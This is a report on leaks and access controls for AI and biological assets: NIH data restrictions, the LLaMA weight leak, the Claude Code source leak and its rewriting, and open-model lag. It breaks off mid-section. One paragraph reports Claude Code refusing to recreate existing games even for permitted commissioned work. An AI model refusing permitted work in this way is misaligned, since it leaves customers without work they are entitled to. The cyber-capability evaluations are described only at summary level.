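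ABCD Study's *What happened that led to the New York Times article of 1/24/2026?* says that those named in the article gave NIH misleading information and broke the terms of use, but that the incident did not expose names, addresses or birth dates. This makes the children harder to identify, but their data was still used for a purpose they and their families never accepted. Removing identifiers does not control how data is used, and NIH relied heavily on applicants' honesty for that.

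### The restrictions of 2025

In April 2024, NIH told its committees to reject new requests from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. Starting on 4 April 2025, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) barred institutions in those countries from its controlled repositories. The ban also ended projects already under way, a spokesperson said in Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*. NIH also restricted the use of controlled data in generative AI models, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Enhancing Security Measures*.

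In September, NIH (2025) extended its security rules to human biospecimens, such as stored blood and tissue. Anyone with a suitable sample and the right equipment could sequence it again and get around restrictions that covered only the data file.

In December, NIH (2025) published a draft policy that would require controlled access for many more kinds of human data, including protein measurements and images of the face. The draft has an exception for participants who explicitly consent to open sharing, if their institution finds the risk very low. Someone would have to review each request and verify who is making it, so a database requiring only registration would not count as controlled. NIH would not require institutions to restrict data they had already shared.

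### Why measurements are costly to reproduce

Biological data may be much harder than text or code to replace for a competitor who has never had a copy. The students who rebuilt GPT-2's dataset could collect the same kind of web pages from their desks. Replacing laboratory measurements requires samples, instruments, trained staff and time to repeat failed experiments. Work on dangerous viruses also requires a suitable laboratory. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this difficulty makes data a promising point of control, since computing and coding skills are now widely available.

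Some studies take a long time no matter how much money a competitor has. The ABCD Study has followed more than 10,000 young people for ten years, according to ABCD Study's *Good open science improves the lives of America's youth*. A rival with more staff would still need ten years to observe the same span of adolescent development, and would have to recruit families willing to take part. A description of the study, or even its full computer code, would not supply those observations.

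Public collections remove much of this advantage, as the Protein Data Bank did for teams rebuilding AlphaFold 3. High-quality biological datasets are still scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of the National Academies' findings. That scarcity gives holders of new measurements some control, but it also makes useful models harder for scientists to build.

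Reproducing the data can also become cheaper. Bloomfield and colleagues expect collection of pathogen data to advance quickly and want the Board to update its rules regularly. They consider international agreement essential in the long run because a laboratory in another country may produce and publish similar data.

### Slower research, unequal access and late controls

Even a short delay in sharing data can cause harm when a new disease is spreading. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the proposed levels would have worked early in that pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about pathogens causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. But early data are most valuable while officials are still deciding whether an outbreak is significant, so the exception would have to take effect very quickly.

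Researchers also have reason to worry about ordinary delays, since NIH committees can take months to decide. Some scientists find the decisions arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Bloomfield and colleagues propose deadlines and appeals partly in response to these complaints. They also recognise that many small laboratories could not afford secure environments with enough computing power for AI, and ask Congress to fund a shared platform that could charge fees to cover its running costs.

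NIH's country ban creates a different inequality. Researchers in the six countries made about 7% of requests in 2023, almost all of them from China, and committees had approved these at about the same rate as other requests. Fierce Biotech reports that the ban covers a cancer statistics database that scientists in China used heavily. An honest cancer researcher in China can no longer qualify, but an impostor with a convincing American affiliation may still get in. Checking identities and auditing use would address the known breaches more directly. NIH says, however, that reviewing applications from these countries took too much work and that it would probably have rejected many of them anyway.

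The ban also came after years of approvals. If NIH approved requests from these countries at its overall 2023 rate, it accepted roughly 2,600 of them that year. NIH can tell former users to delete what they downloaded, but it cannot readily confirm that they have. The proposed virus controls would avoid this problem for unpublished measurements, provided the Board classified them before their first public release.

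## LLaMA, 2023: a model shared with approved researchers and leaked

In February 2023, Meta announced the language model LLaMA and offered its weights to researchers who applied for them, much as NIH offers genetic data. Unlike NIH, Meta did not control its applicants' funding. About a week later, the weights leaked onto a public file-sharing network.

### What Meta offered

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), published on 24 February, invited applications from academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories around the world. Meta granted access case by case, under a licence for non-commercial research. Its *LLaMA* repository on the code-sharing site GitHub directed applicants to a Google form, and Meta emailed download links to those it approved.

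Meta said that most researchers could not afford to train or run large models, and that this held back work on problems such as bias and false statements. A website like the one for AlphaFold 3 would have suited such work poorly because it gave no access to the model's weights.

LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, describe how Meta trained fairly small models on unusually large amounts of text, which costs more at first but makes the finished model cheaper to run. They compared LLaMA with two models whose weights were not public, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

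| Test | GPT-3 (175 billion) | LLaMA (13 billion) | LLaMA (65 billion) | PaLM (540 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 51.4 | 52.7 | 56.0 | 53.0 |
| High-school reading exams (RACE) | 45.5 | 47.2 | 51.6 | 49.1 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8k) | Not given | 17.8 | 50.9 | 56.5 |
| Short programming tasks (HumanEval) | Not given | 15.8 | 23.7 | 26.2 |

The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests and ran on a single processor. Unlike chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, LLaMA only continued the text a user gave it, so a user who wanted an explanation of relativity had to write the start of one.

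### The leak

A link to the files appeared on the message board 4chan on Friday 3 March, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* dates the post to Thursday evening and attributes it to a user called "llamanon". The link led to a torrent, a set of files that people download in pieces from one another. Someone then proposed adding the torrent to Meta's GitHub page, beside the application form, to "save bandwidth".

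Whoever made the torrent had accidentally included the download link that Meta had sent them. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn, noticed that the link still worked and published *llama-dl*, a short program that downloaded the weights directly from Meta. Meta shut off the link about two hours later. In an interview transcript he posted, Presser says he then needed only 90 minutes to put all the files on his own server and point the program there.

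The four models totaled about 235 gigabytes. Hosting companies usually charge for every gigabyte downloaded, so a popular download of this size could have cost Presser thousands of dollars, but he found a service that didn't charge for data transfer. He also confirmed that his files were identical to those in the torrent.

Presser thought Meta could identify the leaker by comparing the link with its records. That would have let Meta hold one person responsible, but not recover the weights. Meta did not deny the leak. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported Meta's statement that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and that the company still considered its approach a good balance between responsibility and openness.

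### Takedown notices and the torrent

Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted LLaMA or helped people get it. In *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face employee writing as osanseviero announced an investigation of one page and asked the page's owner and Meta to comment publicly.

Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) to GitHub, dated 20 March, 17 days after the leak, listed only the address of Presser's program but added that "all or most" of its forks, other users' copies of the program, infringed to the same extent. As GitHub explains in *A Better DMCA Process*, it disables forks only if a notice explicitly includes them. This one did, so GitHub processed it against the whole network of 403 repositories, including Presser's. Meta's agent had reviewed only what the notice calls a representative number of forks, a practice that can affect repositories that do not infringe.

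Presser's repository held a program for downloading LLaMA's weights, which were stored separately on his server, so the 403 repositories were not 403 copies of the model. The takedown made the program harder to find but did not delete the weights.

Presser contested the notice. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the site then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the material unless the copyright owner sues. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* reports that GitHub restored it and that Meta appeared to have taken no further legal action.

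The takedown notices could not stop the torrent. A central host can delete a file from its server in response to a single legal demand, which can cut off thousands of users. A torrent's files stay available as long as the connected users have all the pieces between them, so a rights holder would have to pursue those users one at a time.

Peer-to-peer copying can be slow and unreliable. Presser's torrent download was going to take more than 16 hours, while Meta's link let him start experimenting within about 30 minutes. Popular torrents can also die out when people stop sharing them. Users therefore tended to prefer a central host and keep a torrent as a backup. In *Could someone put this file in a torrent, please?*, a discussion edmundronald started on Hugging Face about a LLaMA derivative, one user asked why anyone wanted a torrent when the site was so fast. Another suggested that a torrent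 would protect the model from a takedown by Meta.

### Why approving users is a weak control

A leak by any one approved researcher was enough to make the weights public. Suppose that each of n recipients leaks the file with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that one recipient keeps it private is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

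1 − (1 − p)^n

The values of p below are illustrations, not estimates for LLaMA:

| Recipients | Chance of a leak if p = 0.1% | Chance of a leak if p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 5% |
| 100 | 10% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% |

To keep the overall risk of a leak below 10% with 1,000 recipients, a developer would need people of whom fewer than about one in 9,500 would ever leak the model. Meta did not say in its announcement how many people it expected to approve. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), asked Meta for that number and its criteria for choosing recipients.

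Recipients do not act independently. They share servers, colleagues and online communities, and all have passed the same checks. Suppose the checks are equally likely to work perfectly, so that nobody leaks, or badly, so that each recipient has a 0.2% chance of leaking. The average chance per recipient is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one leak among 1,000 recipients falls from 63% to 43%, because leaks are concentrated in the cases where the checks work badly.

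Other omissions make the formula underestimate the risk of a leak. Someone who wants to leak a model has a strong reason to apply for it, so the least trustworthy people may be overrepresented among applicants. A company that approves more people may examine each one less carefully, so p may rise with n. The risk also grows the longer recipients keep the file, since a hacker can steal it from a laboratory that would never leak it deliberately.

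The senators asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use LLaMA through an online service or on computers that Meta controlled. Either option would have let Meta provide access without handing out copies, and close the account of anyone who broke the terms. But an online service that returned only text would have ruled out much of the research Meta wanted to encourage, and giving researchers deeper access on Meta's machines would have required Meta to supply the computing power.

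### Whether copyright protects weights

In his counter-notice, Presser argued that the material did not qualify for copyright. Meta did not sue, so no court ruled on his argument. GitHub's initial removal doesn't show that Meta's claim was valid, since a host normally acts on a properly completed notice without judging the claim.

American copyright law protects original expression by human authors but not facts, ideas or methods. Programmers write a model's code, so copyright usually covers it. The weights, which are billions of numbers, are harder to classify because no engineer chooses them individually to express anything. A training program calculates them by adjusting them to make the model's predictions more accurate.

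A developer can reply that people made creative decisions about what went into the model. Touvron and colleagues chose the sources and how much of each to use, and filtered web pages partly by whether they resembled pages that Wikipedia cites. Copyright can protect a creative selection of material, but it might cover only the dataset and not the numbers that a program calculated from it. The answer may also vary by country, because European law separately protects investment in databases.

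Whether copyright covers model weights matters because the people who downloaded the torrent had never agreed to Meta's licence. Meta could accuse the leaker of breaking the licence either way, but it would have needed some other right to act against the downloaders, and it claimed copyright.

Plagiarism Today notes that commentators found the claim ironic, since Meta had trained its models on copyrighted works without permission. LLaMA's training data included Books3, a large collection of books that Presser had compiled in 2020, when he was helping to start EleutherAI.

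### From data centres to laptops

Training the largest LLaMA took 2,048 processors about 21 days, or roughly a million processor-hours. At the rental price of $2 an hour that Presser quoted in March 2023, that would cost about $2 million, not counting staff and failed experiments. People who downloaded the weights avoided this cost and needed only a machine that could run them.

Volunteers also quickly reduced the hardware needed to run LLaMA. Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, so the 65-billion-parameter version takes up about 130 gigabytes of memory. Rounding the weights to 8 bits halves this with little loss of quality. By 5 March, one user was running the largest model on a single rented processor for $1.50 an hour. Instructions for graphics cards with just 6 gigabytes of memory followed on 9 March, according to *Meta's LLaMA 4-bit chatbot guide for language model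 hackers and engineer* (cedrickchee, 2023). With 4-bit weights, the smallest LLaMA takes up about 3.5 gigabytes. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that Simon Willison, a programmer, ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a MacBook.

At first, many people who tried the leaked model thought it was poor. Presser traced the problem to the settings in Meta's code for generating text, which made the output too random and did nothing to discourage repetition. He posted better settings by 7 March, so the lack of this tacit knowledge held people back for only a few days.

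The same month, researchers at Stanford announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA they had trained further to follow instructions. They used Self-Instruct, a method in which a language model writes many of the training instructions and answers. A copy of Wikipedia's article on iiab.live describes the result as comparable to one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, "at a modest cost". In early March, Presser had predicted that somebody would probably turn LLaMA into something like ChatGPT within a year or so.

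Stanford respected Meta's terms and withheld Alpaca's weights while it discussed their release with the company. It also took down its public demonstration, which had produced false and troubling answers. Neither decision stopped the work from spreading, because several open-source projects used Alpaca's training examples to fine-tune LLaMA. This was cheap only because Meta had already paid to train LLaMA.

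Some volunteers still sent people to Meta's form. One was justine (2023), a contributor to llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on ordinary computers. An April announcement by justine of a faster way to load the weights told new users to request access from Meta, although the program worked equally well with leaked weights.

### Llama 2

On 18 July 2023, four and a half months after the leak, Meta released Llama 2 in sizes up to 70 billion parameters. Meta's *Llama 2* repository offers the weights to "individuals, creators, researchers and businesses of all sizes" who accept the licence. Users still had to request a download link, and Meta later warned them that links expired after 24 hours and a certain number of downloads. These limits make it harder to reuse someone else's link, as Presser had done, but do not affect files that users have already saved.

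The leak may have encouraged Meta to open its next model, since it had shown how much useful software unpaid outsiders would write for Meta's models. Meta had other reasons too. Its chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success, according to the senators' letter. Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, wrote in March that Meta was using open access to distinguish itself from its competitors.

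### Warnings of misuse and the evidence

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the leak had left LLaMA "in the worst place of all", relatively closed to the general public but available to every malicious person who looked for it. Stanford's caution with Alpaca gives his view some support, since the rules mainly restrained people who were willing to follow them.

The senators feared that criminals would use LLaMA for fraud, malware and harassment. They pointed out that ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be from someone's son who needed money, while LLaMA wrote it. They also argued that a company can update a hosted model when it discovers abuse, but not the copies on other people's computers. The second argument is stronger, because a swindler can write such a note without any model, and the senators themselves described criminals misusing ChatGPT.

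Their examples of what people had actually done with LLaMA were much milder. Some people had used it to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford had withdrawn its Alpaca demonstration. *Runaway LLaMA* adds a chatbot called BasedGPT, which users prompted to produce hate speech. Its creator said he had downloaded LLaMA legitimately, so even this case may not have depended on the leak.

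These reports don't show that serious misuse was rare, because someone who runs a model at home leaves no record with the developer, and nobody can tell from a fraudulent email which model wrote it. Presser expected the benefits to outweigh the harm, and recalled that people had once called GPT-2 dangerous too. But he thought that sharing models this way might become dangerous within ten years. Clark wrote that nobody fully knew what these models could do, so each widely distributed one added to the chance that someone would discover a dangerous ability. The lack of known disasters with LLaMA is weak evidence against Clark's concern, especially for today's far more capable open-weight models.

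The release of Llama 2 in July 2023 also limits how much harm anyone can attribute to the leak. From then on, a scammer could get a newer model of similar size from Meta by accepting a licence, so the leak's main effect was to give the public a model of this quality a few months early.

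## Claude Code, 2026: leaked source code and its rewriting

In 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. The company used copyright claims to have copies removed from GitHub, but a developer had already started rewriting the program in another language with the help of AI.

### What leaked and what did not

Claude Code lets a programmer give tasks to one of Anthropic's AI models by typing in a terminal, a text window for controlling a computer. It is a harness, the software that connects a model to files and tools. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) describes how Claude Code reads and edits files, runs commands, manages the model's input and intercepts dangerous operations.

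Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. The harness sends the request to the model with a list of available tools. The model outputs a command to read a file, and the harness opens the file and sends back the text. The model then outputs a change. The harness checks that it has permission, edits the file, runs the test and returns the result. These steps repeat until the test passes or the model stops without a fix. The harness runs on the programmer's computer, while the model runs on a server elsewhere.

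Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry of software packages, in a compressed form that computers can run but people can hardly read. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic mistakenly included a source map in version 2.1.88. A source map is a debugging file that links compressed code to the original, so that programmers can trace an error to the line that caused it. The file pointed to an archive in Anthropic's cloud storage, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), and a security researcher, Chaofan Shou, quickly found it. The archive held about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of code.

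Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said staff had got one manual step of the release wrong. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a similar mistake had exposed an early version in February 2025.

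The leaked source code showed how Anthropic prepares instructions and background information for its models. It also contained dozens of unreleased features, including an assistant that keeps working while the user is away and a way for Claude to learn from its past sessions. Competitors could read about these plans in an afternoon, and deleting the files afterwards would not erase what they had learned. The weights of Anthropic's models did not leak, so anyone with the code still needed access to a model.

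### The mistaken takedowns

Copies appeared on GitHub within hours. Anthropic withdrew the faulty version and asked GitHub to remove the copies. As with LLaMA, the notice claimed that most forks infringed too, so GitHub disabled the whole network. APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* quotes GitHub's description of an "entire network of 8.1K repositories". Some reports wrongly give this figure as the number of notices.

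Some of these repositories contained no leaked code and were lawful forks of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that GitHub disabled one fork that contained only examples, documentation and "skills", which are reusable instructions for the model. Gergely Orosz, who writes a technology newsletter, called the takedowns an abuse of the law. Cherny said they were unintentional, and his colleague Thariq Shihipar blamed "a communication mistake", according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*.

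Anthropic then narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks, about 1% of those GitHub had disabled. It no longer asked GitHub to disable the rest, though some of them may also have been unlawful.

Anthropic had encountered the network rule before, in March 2025, when GitHub (2025) applied one of the company's notices to 438 repositories. According to GitHub figures cited in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026), 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories in 2025, or about 18 each. A host that removes material promptly keeps its legal protection against copyright claims, so it has good reason to act first and correct mistakes later. In the meantime, developers who have done nothing wrong lose access to their work. Some of them have suggested that anyone who sends a notice should pay a refundable deposit.

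Copies also survived outside GitHub, as copies of LLaMA had. Freire (2026) notes in *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright* that the files were still available on other code-sharing sites and decentralised networks two weeks after the leak.

### Expression, ideas and clean rooms

Copyright covers expression but not ideas or methods, so Anthropic cannot use it to stop a competitor's harness from asking permission before deleting a file. Anthropic may be able to stop the competitor from copying the code that does this. Copyright sometimes protects a program's detailed structure as well as its exact wording, which makes it hard to say how closely a new program can legally follow an old one.

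| How a programmer makes the new program | Does copyright in the original restrict it? |
|---|---|
| Copies the files | Yes, as far as copyright protects them |
| Translates the files closely into another programming language | Often, because a translation can retain the original's protected structure |
| Reads the files, then writes a program with the same functions | Only if the new program includes protected expression |
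| Works from a description of the functions, without seeing the files | Generally not |

The last method is the basis of clean-room engineering. One team studies the original and writes a specification of what the new program must do. A second team, which never reads the original code, writes the program from that specification. If parts of the two programs look alike, the second team can argue that the similarities come from the task rather than from copying. Jenkins refers to Computer Associates v. Altai, an American case in which a company rewrote part of its program using programmers who had not seen the disputed code.

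Clean-room engineering is expensive because a company must pay for two teams and keep records of what each saw. The law does not require it. A programmer who has read the original may still write a lawful replacement, but will find it harder to prove that the new code contains nothing protected.

### Whether claw-code qualifies

Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, began his rewrite, claw-code, within hours of the leak. He says in the project's description, *Rewriting Project Claw Code* (instructkr, 2026), that he woke at 4 a.m. to news of the leak, rebuilt the core features in Python, and published the result before sunrise. He used Codex, a coding tool from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, along with software that let several AI agents work together and review the code.

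Jin's account doesn't fit his term for this, a "clean-room Python rewrite", because he describes no separate team that worked only from a specification. He studied the leaked code to understand how it worked, and the same overnight session ran "from reading the original harness structure to producing a working Python tree". His repository held the leaked code before he removed it, and it includes a command that compares the rewrite with a local copy of the original.

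An AI version of a clean room is at least possible. One agent could read the original code and write a specification, and another could write the program from it. Using separate agents isn't enough, though, unless the second has no access to the original files. A person would also have to check that the specification didn't include the original's code, and record what each agent had received.

Low textual similarity between two programs doesn't show that one was written independently of the other. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (2026) makes this point about rewrites by AI tools that have read the original. For example, a Python translation of a TypeScript program may share few exact phrases with it yet follow the same structure throughout. The claw-code project says that independent audits found none of Anthropic's code in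 it. Even if the audits are right about literal copying, a court might still find that the rewrite took protected structure.

Although Jin's method fails the clean-room test, claw-code may still be lawful. Jenkins thinks it is probably a derivative work, which would need Anthropic's permission. Freire considers a close rewrite risky but says its legality depends on whether Jin took protected expression or only ideas and functions. To decide, a court would have to compare the programs in detail and set aside everything that copyright doesn't cover.

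Jin could also argue fair use, an American defence that allows some copying without permission. Courts have accepted it for companies that copied code to make their products work with another company's system. Freire thinks the defence would be weak for a close rewrite of Claude Code, because the original was unpublished and the new program could replace it in the market. Jenkins is less certain and says the law is untested on these facts. At the end of April, claw-code was still on GitHub.

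### Who owns code that an AI wrote

Before the leak, Cherny wrote that "pretty much 100%" of his team's code came from Claude. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Will Anthropic stop boasting its “100% vibe coded” computer programs* (2026) points out that this could weaken the company's copyright, since American law protects only human authorship. Other accounts say AI wrote about 90% of Claude Code. Neither figure shows which of the 512,000 leaked lines were written by humans and which by AI.

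The US Copyright Office holds that prompts alone don't give people enough control over an AI system's output to make them its authors. The Office says repeating and revising a prompt doesn't change this, because the user is mostly choosing among results. ChatGPT Is Eating the World disagrees, and courts haven't settled the question.

In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler v. Perlmutter, leaving in place a ruling that a work with no human author cannot be copyrighted. Programmers usually have a stronger claim than Stephen Thaler, who named an AI system as the sole author of his image and claimed no creative contribution himself. In Allen v. Perlmutter, an artist used more than 600 prompts and then edited the image by hand. That case was still undecided when Evren reviewed the law in *Who Owns the Code Claude Wrote*, and no court had applied the human-authorship rule to code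 from an AI programming tool.

Evren suggests looking for creative decisions by people, such as choosing a program's structure, rejecting some of the AI's proposals or reorganising what it wrote. An engineer who redesigns a module over several sessions has a reasonable claim to authorship, but one who types a single sentence, runs the tests and accepts five new files probably doesn't. Records of prompts and changes could therefore matter in court.

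Freire expects Anthropic to have some protection even if Claude wrote most of the text, because its engineers may have selected and arranged the parts creatively. This would help Anthropic more against exact copies than against a rewrite that changes the arrangement. Under the same rule, Jin may be unable to stop other people from copying much of claw-code if Codex wrote most of it, though a developer who wanted the program to spread would have little reason to object.

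### What cheap rewriting changes

Translating a large program used to take skilled programmers a long time. A programmer who translated and tested 200 lines a day would need 2,560 working days, or about ten years, to translate the 512,000 lines of Claude Code. A company could hire ten programmers and finish in about a year, but by then the original would have changed, and the company might have done better to spend the money on its own design.

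The expense of rewriting software protected it even where copyright did not. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) makes this argument about copyleft licences, which let people change and share a program if they distribute their versions on the same terms. Companies had a reason to comply as long as rewriting the program cost more than complying. AI tools make rewriting cheaper, and they can draw on the original program, which already contains a working solution to each problem.

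An early dispute involved chardet, a Python library that detects a text file's character encoding. A developer used Claude to rewrite it and released the result under a more permissive licence than the original's. He called it a clean-room implementation, but other programmers objected that Claude might have learned from the original code during training. If it had, withholding the old files during the rewrite wouldn't have made its work independent. The dispute ended without a court ruling.

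Jin's project shows that such work can begin quickly and still leave much unfinished. Freire and Evren write that he translated the entire program overnight, but he claimed only to have rebuilt its core features. He wrote that the Python version was not yet a full replacement and could do less than the original. Its files of commands and tools contained what he called "metadata", so part of the early work seems to have been listing what the original contained. The project's later page, *Claw Code*, lists 96% of the code as Rust, another programming language, which suggests that the overnight version was mainly a starting point.

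Jin reported that the project received 50,000 stars on GitHub within two hours, but stars don't measure how well it worked either. A star is only a bookmark, and many people may have added one out of curiosity.

Even an incomplete rewrite of leaked code can preserve what people learned from the leak. Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the programmer who rewrote the code wanted to keep the information available without risking a takedown. Anthropic can justify a notice against an exact copy fairly easily. To remove a rewrite, it would have to explain which protected parts the rewrite contained, and then perhaps do the same for the next version in another language.

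Companies that sell AI tools can refuse to help with some copying. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers complained in November 2026 that Claude Code was refusing to recreate existing games, even for commissioned work. Such a rule can block customers who have permission as well as those who don't. It also applies only to the company's own tool, and Jin had used a competitor's.

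### What competitors gained

Early reports predicted that the leak would help Anthropic's competitors. *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*, published by The Decoder, said the leak gave them a blueprint and weakened Anthropic's advantage. Axios called the leak a free engineering education but said it would not sink the company. These predictions were reasonable in the first days, before anyone could observe an effect on sales.

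Competitors still lacked Anthropic's models. A harness can send requests to another company's model, but the same instructions may work less well with that model, because Anthropic can develop its harness and models together. Even if AI could quickly explain what a particular file did, competitors also lacked the tacit knowledge of Anthropic's engineers, such as what they had already tried.

Competitors needed the code less than early reports implied. Outside developers had already reverse-engineered parts of Claude Code before the leak. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a study of how harnesses affect the quality of coding agents, examined the March 2026 source code of five competing products, including Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. A company could learn how to build a harness by studying these, without using Anthropic's files. The leak added Anthropic's particular solutions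 and, perhaps more usefully, its unreleased plans.

In September 2026, *Harness Engineering* (2026) still described Claude Code and Codex as the two dominant commercial coding agents. OpenAI publishes Codex's source code, so a company evidently doesn't need to keep its harness secret to compete. Anthropic and OpenAI can charge for access to their models even when someone else has a copy of the harness.

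*Harness Engineering* also found the two products becoming more alike. Codex had adopted Claude Code's plugin format and its terms for hooks, which let users run their own commands at set points in a task. This is weak evidence that OpenAI used the leak, because developers who write plugins and hooks need to know these formats anyway. OpenAI also has an ordinary commercial reason to adopt them, since compatibility makes it easier for Claude Code's users to switch to Codex.

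No public figures seem to separate the leak's effect on sales from the effects of new models, prices and features. Claude Code's position in September makes a collapse in its market unlikely, but Anthropic may have lost some of its lead on the features it had not yet released.

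## How quickly open models match closed ones

The Claude Code leak didn't include the weights of Anthropic's models, but competitors can also catch up by building their own. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download. It rivalled the best American models on some tests, although Anthropic and OpenAI had published neither the weights nor the full training methods of their competing models.

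### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, offered it as a hosted service and promised the weights by 27 July (*Kimi K3*, 2026). The company met that deadline and also published a technical report and three of its training tools, according to Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026). Other developers could therefore study K3 in far more detail than they could the American models.

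K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 43 times as many as the largest LLaMA. Its mixture-of-experts design divides much of the network into sections, called experts, and activates only some of them for each piece of text. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, says K3 effectively uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. This saves a great deal of calculation, but the computer still has to store all 896.

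K3's results varied widely between tests. One ranking uses people's votes to score models on front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. K3 scored 1,679, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 1,631 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,618, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. On the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, K3 got only about 39% right, far behind the leaders.

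Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In another test, models tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. The strongest models ran code of their own choosing in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none.

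Commentators therefore drew very different conclusions from the evidence. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put K3 at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six. Thezvi's view fits the evidence better, because the mathematics and cyber results show large gaps that cannot be seen in a coding ranking.

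### The measured lags

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. To estimate how far open models lagged behind closed ones up to October 2025, it plotted the scores of the best open and closed models over time and measured how much later the open models reached each score. It counted an open model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant.

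On average, open models were 3.5 months behind closed ones, though the 90% confidence interval ran from 1.1 months to 5.3. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model matched the leading closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a month after that model's release.

Using a different method, Epoch AI calculated that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag was the time between the two dates. The threshold for "significantly better" favours open models, because Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results and required the open model to win in only 5% of those trials. If the open model had to score higher outright, the average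 lag would be six months.

Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached on 18 November 2025. By score alone, K2.6 was therefore more than six months behind on 28 May. But the uncertainty in its score ran from about 148 to 159, so it could match a later closed model under the more generous rule.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only cyber skills. The institute tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. Their results were similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025, the institute had found a lag of six to ten months.

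CAISI estimates that individual open models are about six to eight months behind on general ability. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combined tests of mathematics, science, software and cyber skills using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. The method estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, so models can be compared even if they took somewhat different tests. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to about 91%.

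yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used another combined score, from the company Artificial Analysis, and looked for the earliest closed model that had scored at least as high. GLM-5.2 appears in all three of these studies:

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
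| Combined cyber score (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Combined general score (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attack (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The same model was three to seven months behind, depending on the test and on how the evaluators matched it with a closed model.

### Why the figures differ

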